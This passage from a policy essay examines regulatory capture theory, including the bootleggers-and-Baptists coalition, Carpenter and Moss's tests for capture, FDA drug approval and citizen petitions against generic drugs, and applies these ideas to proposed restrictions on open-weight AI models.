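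Yandle's theory can explain why a worldwide agreement became easier once the largest producer wanted one, and why that agreement was gradual and left room for new products. Whether the rule was right depended on whether CFCs destroy ozone, which the theory doesn't address. Bootleggers also don't always collect the full reward. In 1990 Congress taxed the windfall profits on the remaining CFCs and restricted some of DuPont's substitutes, while electronics firms switched to cleaning circuit boards with water-based solutions. Maxwell and Briscoe advise environmentalists to look for more such coalitions of "the green and the greedy".

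### The theory in the argument about AI

The best-known use of the theory against AI regulation is Marc Andreessen's *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). Andreessen co-founded Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups. In his account, the Baptists sincerely believe that AI threatens humanity, while the bootleggers are chief executives who would profit if regulation created a cartel of approved AI companies, protected from start-ups and open-source competitors. Fortune (2023) reported that he repeated the comparison on a podcast the following month.

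Andreessen grants that the Baptists may be sincere and even right, but argues that the bootleggers win anyway. His example is the Dodd-Frank reform of 2010. Campaigners wanted to break up the largest American banks, and those banks are now much larger. This is a fair warning, but one example does not show that the bootleggers always win at the Baptists' expense. Under the Montreal Protocol, both groups got much of what they wanted.

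Andreessen also suggests that anyone paid to warn about AI is probably a bootlegger. That use of the term is too broad, since Baptist ministers are paid too. In Yandle's theory, bootleggers profit from the restriction itself. If a financial interest were enough to dismiss an argument, Andreessen's own essay could be dismissed too. Point Nine's *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, a reply from another firm that invests in AI start-ups, objects that he dismisses serious researchers such as Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell.

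Safety advocates reply that they held their views before there was an industry to protect. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 about machines that pursue purposes their makers did not intend, and Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, eight years before ChatGPT. This is a good answer to the charge that the moral advocates, or "Baptists", are secretly motivated by profit. It doesn't answer Andreessen's main argument, which is that companies seeking to profit from regulation, the "bootleggers", benefit from the support of sincere advocates. Some people with long-standing fears about AI also went on to found or fund the leading labs, so their convictions and financial interests now favor the same policies. The early warnings were mostly about machines escaping human control, so they only indirectly support a rule about publishing weights.

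Openness also has a coalition of moral and commercial supporters. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), an essay on the website fast.ai, makes the moral case, warning that rules made in the name of safety could concentrate power and undo gains of the Enlightenment. Chipmakers, hosts and investors in start-ups have a commercial interest in openness. Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation* (2023) described the pairing with an analogy. Critics of the newly invented hammer demand that every buyer first get a government licence, while "the hammer industry and their allies in universities" would let anyone buy one and punish assault instead.

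Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, is unusually candid that academics, including himself, have an interest in open models because university research relies heavily on them. He thinks Nvidia benefits when many companies train and run models and none is strong enough to design its own chips, and he notes that Hugging Face's business is a platform for sharing models. Artzi is a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind. He discloses that job and deliberately leaves Google out of the discussion.

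With both moral and commercial supporters on each side, Yandle's theory no longer predicts which side will win. It may still help predict which restrictions are easiest to pass, which are those that burden people outside both coalitions. A procurement ban on Chinese models nearly meets that condition, but a ban on private use doesn't, because American companies that rely on those models would fight it.

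People who distrust the other side's motives can still find a rule reasonable. *AI Regulations Must Balance Innovation and Risk*, a letter published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, complains of intense lobbying to capture regulators or suppress open source. It still judges a White House order on frontier models to be a reasonable compromise, though it considers this a close call.

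## What it takes to show capture

Opponents of restricting open-weight models often call the restrictions regulatory capture. Commentators made the same charge against banking regulators after the financial crisis of 2007–2009 and against energy regulators after the Gulf of Mexico oil spill of 2010, usually without solid evidence, according to *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014). Carpenter and Moss compare such charges with a murder inquiry. If neighbours heard a son arguing bitterly with his father days before somebody killed the father, the police have good reason to question the son, but the argument isn't enough to convict him.

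### Three things to prove

Carpenter and Moss define capture as an industry intentionally and repeatedly turning regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. The regulation can be a law or the way an agency applies one. Anyone who alleges capture therefore has to give a defensible account of the public interest, show that policy moved away from it toward the industry's interest, and show that the industry wanted this shift and did enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

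Even defining the public interest is difficult. Some people would measure it by what elected majorities repeatedly choose, others by adding up everyone's gains and losses. Carpenter and Moss accept either definition, as long as it is specific enough that someone could show it is wrong. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) asked AI policy experts in 17 interviews which goals regulation should serve, and got 14 different answers. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the interviews, but experts also named innovation, competitiveness, privacy and legal certainty. Someone who puts preventing harm first and someone who puts innovation first can disagree about whether the same licensing law serves the public, and so about whether it could be a case of capture.

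Most of the American restrictions on open weights under discussion in 2026 are bills, drafts or options that officials have considered. Until one takes effect, critics cannot show that policy moved, and can only accuse somebody of attempting capture.

Evidence of intent is often vivid, which makes it easy to overrate. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon afterwards became US attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission, the agency that regulated railways. Olney wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision, that this supervision was "almost entirely nominal", and that the commission would come to share the railways' views as it aged. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it proves only what one interested observer predicted.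 Finding out whether the commissioners took the railways' side requires studying their decisions. A leaked email in which a lab executive hoped for a ban on open weights would have the same limitation.

Carpenter and Moss think the case that comes closest to meeting all three requirements is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which kept new trunk airlines out of the American market for decades. At a Senate hearing in 1975, a Justice Department official blamed the way the board used its discretion, and said that regulators with broad discretion generally use it in favour of the companies they regulate. Even in this case, Carpenter and Moss consider it unproven that the airlines' actions caused the board's policy. They concede that such a demanding test will miss some real capture, but think false alarms are much more common.

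### Strong, weak and corrosive capture

Capture comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it strong if the public would be better off with no regulation, or with a completely new law and agency. They call it weak if the industry's influence reduces the benefits of a rule but the public is still better off with the rule than without it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a testing law prevents $10 billion of expected harm and costs $2 billion. Lobbyists then secure paperwork requirements that drive out small developers and cost another $3 billion. The law is still worth $5 billion to the public, so the capture is weak, and the obvious remedy is to remove the paperwork. If the paperwork cost $9 billion, the law would do more harm than good, and the capture would be strong.

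The distinction depends on results, so a rule that officials wrote entirely to please an industry may still be only weakly captured. Carpenter and Moss suspect that weak capture is fairly common. If they are right, critics of an AI bill have to show both that closed labs shaped it and that what the labs added outweighs whatever safety the bill provides.

Stigler and other early theorists worried about incumbents who acquire rules that keep rivals out. Carpenter and Moss think that in many of the more plausible recent cases, an industry has instead weakened a rule or its enforcement, which they call corrosive capture. In the 1990s and early 2000s, for example, two federal banking agencies ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to the banks they supervised. Abolishing a regulator is an odd remedy for this kind of capture, since the industry wanted weak regulation and the public would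 need a stricter replacement.

Companies may find it easier to cooperate on weakening rules than on building barriers, because lower compliance costs help all of them, while a barrier helps some and hurts others. By that reasoning, open and closed developers could unite against a testing law more easily than closed labs could win a ban that Nvidia and Amazon oppose.

An industry can also win by preventing any rule from passing. This is especially hard to prove because there is no text to examine and bills die for many other reasons, such as a veto, a Senate filibuster or inertia. Either camp in the open-weight dispute could face a charge of capture, and the same proof is needed against both. It could be capture through an entry barrier if closed labs obtained an unnecessary ban, or corrosive capture if chipmakers and cloud hosts defeated a necessary one.

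### A regulator that nobody has captured

Large, established drug companies tend to get their products approved faster than small, new ones. In the early 1990s, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States, spent less time on applications from companies with more employees and more past applications. Carpenter (2004), in *Protection without Capture*, used a mathematical model to show that this pattern can arise without capture, though capture is an obvious explanation. He assumed that no company has more political influence or better products than another, and found that large companies and early entrants still get faster approvals.

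The regulator in the model wants to protect its reputation for keeping dangerous drugs off the market. It cannot undo an approval, because by the time a drug has harmed enough people to justify a recall, everyone has seen the mistake. Each drug has a danger μ, the rate at which it harms people. The regulator can't observe μ directly and has to learn about it from trials, in which the harm seen by time t is

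X(t) = μt + σz(t)

where z(t) is random noise and σ its strength. If s is the variance of the regulator's initial estimate of μ, meaning how uncertain it is, then after trials lasting t the variance falls to

S(t) = 1 / (1/s + t/σ²)

After approving a drug, the regulator loses μ in reputation every year. At a discount rate of δ those losses are worth μ/δ today, so a regulator that knew μ would approve whenever μ/δ was less than A, the political benefit of approving. But it has only an estimate of μ, and more data might reveal a danger before it takes the irrevocable step of approval. It therefore waits until the estimate is below δA by a margin that shrinks as the uncertainty does. As a result, practically no drug is approved very quickly. A large company can absorb the delay, while a start-up with a single product may run out of money.

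Familiarity gives established companies a further advantage. The regulator is uncertain about both the drug and the company that makes it, and it learns about the company from each application. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the drug contributes a variance of 1, an unknown company adds another 1, and σ² is 2, with time in years. If the regulator has no doubts left about an established company, that company's new drug starts with a variance of 1. A newcomer's drug starts at 2 and needs a year of trials to reach the same level, 1/(1/2 + 1/2) = 1. Carpenter shows that a familiar company with a somewhat poor safety record can even beat an unknown one with identical trial results.

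The third advantage comes from organised patients, who press the regulator hardest when they have no treatment. AIDS activists swamped FDA headquarters while a drug called ddI was under review, and the agency approved it quickly. When the price of AZT, an existing AIDS drug, angered patients, they protested on Wall Street instead. In the model, people who get a working treatment stop pressing for another. If a disease affects 100,000 people and the first drug cures half of them, it helps 50,000. A second drug that cures 60% is better, but half the patients no longer need it, so it helps only 30,000 and patients press less for its approval. The advantage can reverse if the later drug is much better. Large companies can often afford to enter new markets first, so pressure from patients ends up speeding the approval of those companies' products.

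A government office that tested AI models before release might behave the same way. It would know OpenAI and Anthropic from many earlier submissions but have no experience with a new developer. It would also have more reason to wait before approving an open release, because the release could not be reversed. An honest office could therefore favour large closed labs for years, and its approval times might look much like those of a captured office.

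The model takes the flow of applications as given, although real companies adjust what they submit to how strict the regulator is. It also assumes that the regulator forgets nothing, although real staff leave. It does not show that the FDA is free of capture, and when Carpenter adds political influence to the model, the advantage of entering early grows. But familiarity and capture lead to different predictions. If familiarity is responsible, a company's size should matter much less, perhaps not at all, once researchers account for its past applications. The advantage of early drugs should also depend on how well organised patients are, whereas a capture theorist would expect it to depend on how well organised companies are.

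### Inferring a purpose from its effects

Stigler recommended a much simpler method. Governments' announced goals are sometimes unrelated to what their policies do, he wrote in 1975, so "the truly intended effects should be deduced from the actual effects". The economist W. Kip Viscusi applied this reasoning to limits on cotton dust in textile mills. Once the large firms had complied, they stopped asking for changes to the rule. Viscusi presumed that they now valued it as a barrier to newcomers, who would have to pay the same costs. Carpenter and Moss reply that the rule may have survived because the public supported it, or because American institutions make any rule hard to change.

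They also cite another economist, Roger Noll, who objects more generally that every regulation redistributes income, so a search for winners is virtually certain to find some. A method that would detect capture in nearly every rule can't distinguish the captured rules from the rest. In *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, Carpenter adds that an agency's decisions may match an industry's wishes because the public wants the same thing.

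Carpenter is right that unequal effects don't prove capture. Stigler's advice is still of some use in deciding where to look, because politicians can claim any purpose they like, while effects are harder to fake. The truck limits in Texas and Louisiana looked suspicious because road wear could not explain one of their details. The railways' gain alone would have been much weaker evidence. Similarly, a slower review for open releases is not very suspicious, since the fact that they can't be undone explains it. An exemption for models already on sale would be more suspicious if those models were as dangerous as the new ones.

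### What an endorsement is worth

Unlike scholars, legislators can't wait for proof and have to vote on incomplete evidence. They can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, to judge how much weight a company's support for a regulation deserves. The formula multiplies the existing odds that a claim is true by how many times more likely the new evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

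The figures in this example are invented. A legislator starts at even odds that a rule is justified. Incumbents back rules that profit them 70% of the time when the rules are justified and 90% of the time when they aren't, perhaps because an unjustified rule is more likely to have been their idea. After they back this one, the odds that it is justified fall to 70 to 90, a probability of 44%. Experts with no stake then endorse the rule, which they are three times as likely to do if it is justified as if it isn't. The odds rise to 210 to 90, a probability of 70%.

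The incumbents' support thus lowered the probability by only six percentage points, and a different assumption about their motives could reverse the direction. If they were public-spirited enough to back 90% of justified rules and 70% of unjustified ones, their support would raise the probability that a rule is justified to 56%. In both cases their support is weak evidence, because they would probably have given it anyway. The table compares other endorsements, each starting again from even odds.

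| Who supports the rule | Chance of support if justified | Chance if not | Probability that it is justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbents who would profit | 70% | 90% | 44% |
| Incumbents who would lose money | 30% | 5% | 86% |
| Experts without a stake | 60% | 20% | 75% |
| Experts whom the incumbents fund | 80% | 75% | 52% |

A company's position is much more informative when it goes against the company's own interest, because companies rarely take such positions without a good reason. Nvidia's signature on a letter defending open models should change few minds, since free models help it sell chips. A request from Nvidia to limit those models would be stronger evidence than the same request from Anthropic. But a closed lab that supports an expensive test isn't necessarily acting against its own interest, since the test may hurt its rivals more.

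Endorsements also have to be independent of each other. Bertrand and colleagues found that companies' donations predict which nonprofits will comment on the same rules as the companies. If the experts in the example depend on a lab's grants, or on test results that only the lab has seen, counting their support separately counts some of the same evidence twice.

### Influence through information and culture

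A company can influence officials without offering them any reward. It can give them more material than they are able to assess, so that the resulting policy gets less scrutiny, even if all the material is accurate. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner described this tactic in a 2010 article on "information capture", which *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of public comments, lists among its sources. Companies can also withhold information. Experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed complained that OpenAI had published less about GPT-4, its leading model at the time, than about earlier models, and that companies shared selected examples of responsible use to make regulation seem less necessary.

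Supporters of regulation have recognised this problem too. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a proposal for rules on the most capable models, warns that regulators will need expertise often found in private companies, and that this may bias the rules toward industry. It also concedes that licensing could concentrate power in the companies that get licences. The House committees relied on such private expertise when they cited an unnamed developer's finding about Zhipu's model.

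James Kwak, another legal scholar, describes a further route, which he calls cultural capture. Officials may come to think like an industry, perhaps without noticing, because they identify with its people, move in the same social circles or defer to their status. Carpenter and Moss count this as capture only if companies set out to shape officials' thinking for private gain and the public lost by it. Wei and colleagues define capture more loosely, as a policy against the public interest that results from industry influence, with no need to show intent. The stricter definition is better for deciding whom to blame. But an official who admires AI engineers too much can do the same damage whether or not anyone encouraged the admiration, and hiring independent experts would help in both cases.

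In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues interviewed current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and other civil society groups, mostly in the United States. They did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. Agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems and solutions policymakers discuss, came up as an important channel in 15 of the 17 interviews. Direct advocacy came up in 13, influence through academia in 10, control of information in nine, and status and the media in seven each. Only one expert mentioned flooding officials with information. The sample was small and not random, and the counts reflect what experts considered important, which may differ from what changed policy.

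Most of these experts feared that industry influence would produce weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and two of them played down the concern. One said that AI companies were not yet seeking protection from competition because they had not successfully commercialised their products. The other thought that regulatory barriers hardly mattered when training a model cost a billion dollars. Both reasons are weaker now. Anthropic has since projected an operating profit, and a competitor can download a capable model instead of training one. The study is therefore better evidence of how companies influence policy than of what they currently want from it. Most of the experts did not think that American AI policy was already captured.

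Later research has counted many more examples. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, from the AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Ireland, identified 27 patterns of corporate capture and found 249 cases that fit them in 100 news articles. The articles covered the European Union's negotiations over its AI Act and three international AI summits between 2023 and 2025. This suggests that reporters often find companies trying to influence AI policy, but a case that fits a pattern does not by itself show that a policy changed or that the public was worse off.

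### Capture by safety rules and capture by their absence

Researchers who worry about capture in AI disagree about where to look for it. The philosopher Thomas Metcalf looks at safety regulation itself, and argues in *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025) that the field offers powerful organisations enormous potential to enrich themselves unjustly through rules. Dickinson cites him for three reasons why AI is especially susceptible: the technology changes quickly, companies know more about it than regulators do, and a few companies hold most of the resources. According to the reference site Longterm Wiki, the paper finds existing proposals to prevent such capture inadequate.

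In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) are more concerned about companies that use safety and privacy measures to avoid binding rules. In 2021, for instance, Google told the European Union that its privacy technology would make it difficult to give regulators the direct access to datasets that a draft of the AI Act required. Companies also describe AI model testing as an immature science. In its 2024 comments on SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, Anthropic gave this as a reason not to legislate too early or in too much detail. Meanwhile, companies publish voluntary commitments based on the same kind of tests. Yew and Judge compare this with backburning, in which firefighters light a controlled fire to stop a larger one.

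They treat open releases as another such measure. Google asked the European Union to leave open-source software out of the AI Act, citing its importance to innovation, and the final law exempts open-source systems outside its high-risk category. The AI Alliance, a coalition that includes Meta and IBM, asked for open-source exceptions throughout SB 1047. Companies use the term loosely, so one may be able to claim such an exception without publishing everything that "open-source" traditionally implies. Meta, for example, called its Llama models open-source, and several news outlets repeated the description though others disputed it.

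Metcalf mainly describes rules that companies turn to their own advantage, while Yew and Judge mainly describe rules that companies weaken or escape. Both could happen in the same dispute, with closed labs seeking too broad a ban and open developers seeking too generous an exemption. The three reasons Dickinson takes from Metcalf apply to either danger, since companies that know more than their regulator can persuade it to drop a good rule as easily as to adopt a bad one.

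Yew and Judge have the more concrete evidence, because they cite particular requests and, in the European case, a law that partly granted one. But they deliberately set aside whether the technologies protect people, and arguing from how a measure functions has the same weakness as Stigler's inference from effects. Google's request shows that the company sought an exemption. Showing that the exemption was capture would also require evidence that the request influenced the law and that the public would have been better off without the exemption. Whether the public would have been better off depends largely on how dangerous the exempted models are.

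## Drug approval and the delay of generic rivals

Drug companies in the United States have profited from a safety law they did not seek, and they have also used safety procedures to keep cheaper copies of their drugs off the market. Decades of records cover both, including counts of new drugs, approval dates and the regulator's written answers to companies.

### The law that followed thalidomide

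In the late 1950s and early 1960s, doctors in 46 countries prescribed a sedative called thalidomide, often for morning sickness. The drug caused severe deformities in more than 10,000 children. Few of them were American, because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, refused to approve it without better evidence that it was safe.

Senator Estes Kefauver had already introduced a bill to control drug companies more tightly and lower their prices. It lacked support in the Senate until the disaster, according to *Orphans in the Market*, a history of drug policy. The companies had lobbied against its price provisions, including a clause requiring them to license patents to competitors after three years. In June 1962, industry lawyers met administration officials and Senate staff, without Kefauver, to rewrite the bill. The version Congress passed that October left out most of the measures meant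 to increase price competition.

A 1938 law required companies to show that a new drug was safe, and approval was automatic unless the FDA objected within 60 days. *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, by Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, lists the changes made by the 1962 amendments. Companies now also had to submit scientific evidence that a new drug worked. Before testing it on people, they had to file a plan and results from animals. The FDA gained control over advertising claims, and a drug was no longer approved automatically if the agency did not object.

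The requirement to prove that a drug works had little to do with thalidomide, which Kelsey had kept off the market under the old law on safety grounds. Control over testing was more relevant, because before 1962 companies could distribute unapproved drugs to doctors as long as the label said they were for investigation, and some American patients had received thalidomide that way.

### The fall in new drugs

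Sam Peltzman published the best-known study of the law in 1973. He found that an average of 42 new chemical entities, meaning drugs with an active compound that nobody had sold before, reached the American market each year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate how many would have appeared without the law, he used data from before 1963 to relate the number of new drugs to measures of demand, such as the number of prescriptions, and projected that relationship forward. He attributed the whole shortfall to the law.

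Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), an admiring profile in a libertarian magazine, reports that he also found the law doubled the cost of developing a drug and cost consumers $50 million a year in higher prices, because fewer drugs competed. The law also kept useful drugs off the market, at a net cost, by his estimate, of $300–400 million a year in preventable sickness and death.

The law may not account for the entire shortfall in new drugs after 1962. Grabowski and colleagues set out several other possible causes. Chemists may have used up the easier discoveries in the 1950s. Better methods of detecting toxicity made testing more expensive, and companies might have adopted them even without the law, to avoid lawsuits. Thalidomide also frightened doctors and manufacturers. Stanley Lebergott, an economist, told a Senate committee that companies would have tested fewer adventurous drugs even "if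 the entire FDA staff had gone fishing". The FDA argued for a time that only unimportant drugs had disappeared, but sales figures cast doubt on this. Drugs introduced from 1957 to 1961 took 20% of the market, while those introduced ten years later took only 5.5%.

Britain offered a way to separate the law from the other causes. British companies had the same science and had been through the same disaster, but they did not have to prove formally that a drug worked until 1971. Grabowski and colleagues compared how many new drugs each country's industry discovered and introduced per million dollars of research. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70 the American figure fell from 0.232 to 0.039, a factor of 5.9. The British figure fell from 0.408 to 0.144, a factor of 2.8. If the other causes affected both countries equally, the factor left over for the American law is

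5.9 / 2.8 ≈ 2.1

so the law roughly doubled the research cost of each new drug. Their more elaborate estimates range from 1.8 to 2.3, which they say is more than a third of the total increase in cost.

The British figures begin in 1960, so the comparison has a baseline of only two years. The other known errors mostly make the estimate too low. Britain began its own safety reviews in 1963, and British companies that wanted to sell in America had to meet the American rules, so regulation probably caused part of the British decline too. Peltzman seems to have been right that the law reduced the number of new drugs, but wrong to attribute the whole fall to it.

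The number of new drugs is also a poor measure of what patients gained when bad ones disappeared. Peltzman used ratings by hospitals and other experts to argue that fewer than 10% of new compounds had been ineffective, both before and after the law. But when the FDA reviewed the drugs already on sale in 1962, it found 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective. The review also covered many combinations of older drugs, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but it does show that many people had been paying for ineffective medicines.

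### Which companies lost

The law burdened smaller companies much more than large ones. Thomas (1990), in *Regulation and Firm Size*, again used Britain for comparison and found "devastating" losses of research productivity at smaller American companies. The largest companies had only moderate losses, and weaker competition apparently increased their sales by more than enough to make up for them.

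The history of this law suggests that the largest companies did not arrange it, although anyone who followed Stigler's advice to deduce a law's purpose from its effects would conclude that they did. The law began as an attack on their prices, and it passed because of a disaster. Their lobbying seems to have got the price provisions removed, which is closer to weakening a law than to acquiring one.

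Slower reviews probably contributed to the uneven burden. Grabowski and colleagues' crude figures put the average approval time at seven months in 1962 and 27 months after 1967. In Carpenter's model of a neutral regulator, such delay can favour large companies even if they have no political influence. If a licensing law for AI drove out small developers, market shares alone could not show whether closed labs had wanted that, but records of what each company asked for beforehand might.

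### How a petition delays a generic drug

A generic drug is a copy of a brand-name drug with the same active ingredient. Since 1984, its maker has not had to repeat the original clinical trials but must show that the copy is bioequivalent, meaning that the body absorbs it in the same way. *Citizen Petitions* (Carrier and Wander, 2012) reports that the first generic usually sells for 5 to 25% less than the brand. The price falls to about half the brand's when a second generic arrives, and to a quarter once there are six or more. The brand loses between 45 and 90% of its market share within a year, so even a few months of delay can be very valuable to its maker.

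One way to get that delay is a citizen petition, a formal request that anyone may send to the FDA. When a generic maker has applied for approval and the patents on the original drug are close to expiring, the brand-name company can petition the FDA not to approve the copy without further studies, arguing that it may be unsafe or may not be equivalent. The FDA has to answer every petition on its merits, which can require lawyers and scientists from several disciplines, and officials hesitate to approve a drug while a safety warning about it is unanswered. A petition costs the company little, so the delay can make it worth filing even if the FDA rejects it.

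In December 2005 Biovail asked the FDA not to approve any generic version of its antidepressant Wellbutrin XL without more studies, citing the risk of seizures and the drug's effects when taken with alcohol. On 1 August 2006 a court found that a generic made by Anchen did not infringe Biovail's patent. That removed the legal barrier, but the petition was still pending. The FDA answered it on 14 December and approved Anchen's drug the same day. It refused most of Biovail's requests, and the studies it agreed to require were ones it already required.

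Carrier and Wander say the delay cost consumers $600 million, but that is roughly the drug's total sales over those months, and patients would still have paid something for a generic. They also cite an estimate of $37 million a month, which would make the cost about $160 million.

In 2007, Congress tried to stop such delays. The FDA may now delay a generic because of a petition only if this is necessary to protect public health, and it must answer the petition within 150 days (originally 180). Over the next three years, brand-name companies filed about 16 petitions a year against generics, up from nine.

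### What denial rates show

Carrier and Wander looked at every petition about current or pending drugs from 2001 to 2010 and found that the FDA denied 81% of those it decided. In *Citizen Petitions*, Carrier and Minniti (2016) studied the petitions from 2011 to 2015 that asked for action against a pending generic. Brand-name companies filed 92% of them, and the FDA rejected 92%.

These rates depend on how one counts mixed decisions, in which the FDA grants some requests and denies others. The FDA's *Sixteenth Annual Report on Delays in Approvals of Applications* lists them separately. It shows that, of the 105 petitions resolved in fiscal years 2011 to 2015, the FDA denied 69% outright, granted 3% and gave a mixed answer to 25%, while petitioners withdrew the rest. Carrier and his co-authors sort mixed decisions by their practical effect. That is reasonable in a case like Biovail's, where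 the part the FDA granted changed nothing, but it requires a judgment about each petition.

Even a correct denial rate is not enough to establish why companies filed. In Carrier and Wander's data, the FDA denied 72% of petitions from generic makers and every petition from universities, doctors, hospitals and other outsiders. The outsiders had no brand-name monopoly to protect, yet the FDA denied their petitions more often than those of companies that had one. Perhaps the FDA is hard to persuade, or has usually considered the problem already. A high denial rate shows that petitions seldom improved safety, which is a good reason not to let them delay approvals automatically, but proving that a particular petition was a pretext takes other evidence.

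### Timing and double standards

Carrier and Minniti found that companies filed 39% of the petitions within six months of a patent or other legal protection expiring. The FDA granted only 2% of these. Bayer filed a petition about Mirena, a contraceptive device, a day before the device's patent expired.

A late petition can be innocent, because a company has little reason to study a rival's drug until one is coming, and new evidence can turn up at any time. So it is more useful to ask how long the company had known about the problem. *Five Actions to Stop Citizen Petition Abuse* (Carrier, 2018) gives the example of the EpiPen, an injector for severe allergic reactions. Teva applied to sell a generic version in 2008 and handed over detailed descriptions of it in a patent lawsuit in 2010. Mylan, which sold the EpiPen, petitioned against Teva's version in January 2015. Mylan was not formally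 a party to the lawsuit, but it worked closely with the manufacturer that was, so it had very probably known the design for more than four years.

Repeated filings can be another sign of pretext. In 2017, the Federal Trade Commission sued ViroPharma over 24 petition filings and 22 other filings about a single drug for intestinal infections. The FTC said the filings contained no supporting clinical data. The courts dismissed the case because the conduct had ended years earlier, so they never decided whether the filings were a pretext.

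The FDA has been able to reject petitions summarily since 2007, but had never done so by 2018. To do so, it had to find that the petitioner's primary purpose was delay and that the petition raised no valid issue on its face. As Carrier points out, officials cannot tell a petitioner's purpose from a document about drug safety. He proposed instead that a company must file within a year of learning about the problem. Officials would still have to establish when the company learned of it, but that is much easier than establishing a motive.

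In 2019 the FDA published a list of signs that a petition may be meant to cause delay. According to the Center for Biosimilars, an industry news site, they include petitioning repeatedly, filing close to a possible approval date, offering little or no data, and demanding stricter tests than the original product had to pass. The number of petitions has since dropped. In the 2023 fiscal year the FDA received four and reported that none had delayed any of the 841 approvals the petitions could have affected. The agency thinks the new policy may have helped. But Carrier objects that the FDA counts no delay if it answers within 150 days, even if it would otherwise have approved the generic sooner.

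A company's demand for stricter tests on its rivals is suspicious when the company tolerates the same danger in its own product. In September 2012 Reckitt Benckiser asked the FDA to refuse generic tablets of Suboxone, a treatment for opioid addiction, unless they came in child-resistant packs of single doses. Reckitt announced it would withdraw its own tablets to protect children, but kept selling them in bottles for about six months. It also had a newer, patented version of the drug to sell instead. The FDA denied the petition in February 2013, approved generic tablets the same day and referred Reckitt's conduct to the Federal Trade Commission. The danger was real, since children had been swallowing the tablets, but Reckitt's continued sales suggest that it did not consider the danger urgent enough to withdraw them immediately.

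Both signs can apply to warnings about open-weight models. If a closed lab publishes a warning in the week a rival releases a free model, the date alone means little, because nobody could have tested that model earlier. The warning would be more suspicious if it described an ability the lab had known about for a year in older models, including its own. One could also ask whether the lab accepts the same test for its closed models, and whether it takes the theft of its own weights as seriously as a rival's decision to publish theirs.

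### Samples withheld for safety

A generic maker needs samples of the original drug, usually a few thousand doses, to prove that its copy is equivalent. It can normally buy them from a wholesaler. But for some dangerous drugs the FDA requires a safety programme that may restrict distribution to registered doctors, pharmacies and patients. Several brand-name companies cited these programmes as a reason not to sell samples to generic makers, who then could not run the tests required for their applications.

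Thalidomide itself became the subject of such a dispute. The FDA approved it in 1998 for a complication of leprosy, and its seller, Celgene, restricted its distribution to keep pregnant women from taking it. That precaution was clearly justified, but Celgene also cited safety when it refused to sell the drug to the generic maker Mylan for testing. Mylan sued in 2014, alleging that Celgene was using the restrictions to protect its monopoly, and the companies settled in 2019. Other companies restricted distribution of drugs for which the FDA had required no safety programme. Turing, for example, became notorious in 2015 for raising the price of Daraprim, a drug used by AIDS patients, by about 5,000%. It sold the drug through a closed network.

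Celgene's restriction made sense for patients, but a much narrower safeguard was available for a laboratory. Mylan could give the drug to volunteers under the same precautions against pregnancy. The FDA reviewed generic makers' plans for such precautions and told brand-name companies that supplying samples would not violate their safety programmes, but it could not make them sell. A 2007 law already forbade companies from using these programmes to block generics, but it gave generic makers no right to sue.

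The CREATES Act, which Congress passed in December 2019, gave generic makers a legal way to obtain samples of brand-name drugs. If a drug is under a restricted-distribution programme, the generic maker first asks the FDA to confirm that its testing plan protects people adequately. The brand-name company then has 31 days to supply enough of the drug on ordinary commercial terms. If it doesn't, the generic maker can sue, and a court can order the sale, award legal fees and impose a payment of up to the company's revenue from the drug during the delay. The act also protects the brand-name company from liability if the generic maker handles the samples carelessly.

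This leaves the safety programme in place for patients. The main change is that the FDA, rather than the company that would lose sales, now decides whether a competitor's precautions are good enough. It also removes a respectable reason for refusing, the fear of being sued for someone else's mistake, so a company that still refuses has few safety arguments left.

### Where the comparison with open weights fails

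When a generic drug turns out to be faulty, its maker can recall it and pharmacists can stop dispensing it. This prevents further harm, though it doesn't undo the harm already done. Nobody can recall a model once people have copied its weights, so wrongly approving an open-weight release is a worse mistake than wrongly approving a generic.

The harm also falls on different people. A bad drug mostly hurts the patients who take it, who have usually consulted a doctor and hope to benefit. Thalidomide was an exception, since it injured children who had no say. A dangerous open model could mostly hurt people who never used it, such as the victims of a cyberattack or an engineered disease. Warnings and informed consent, which drug safety relies on heavily, would not protect them.

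A generic is a copy of a drug that patients have taken for years, and a fairly cheap test can show that the two match. A new open-weight model has no such record and may have abilities that its developer has not found. In this respect it is more like a new drug than a generic, so a thorough first review is easier to justify.

These differences affect how seriously officials should take a late warning from a competitor. Suppose, with invented figures, that one such warning in ten is correct and that investigating it costs the public $100 million in delay. Investigating is worthwhile if a mistaken approval would cause more than $1 billion of harm, since a one-in-ten chance of preventing that much harm is worth $100 million. A faulty generic that its maker recalls within weeks will usually do less harm than that. A model that helped someone start an epidemic would do far more, so officials might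 be right to investigate even if nine out of ten warnings were wrong. But the calculation assumes that the share of correct warnings stays the same. If competitors learned that any warning brought a delay, they would send more of them, and a smaller share would be correct.

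## The telephone monopoly and the claim of harm to the network

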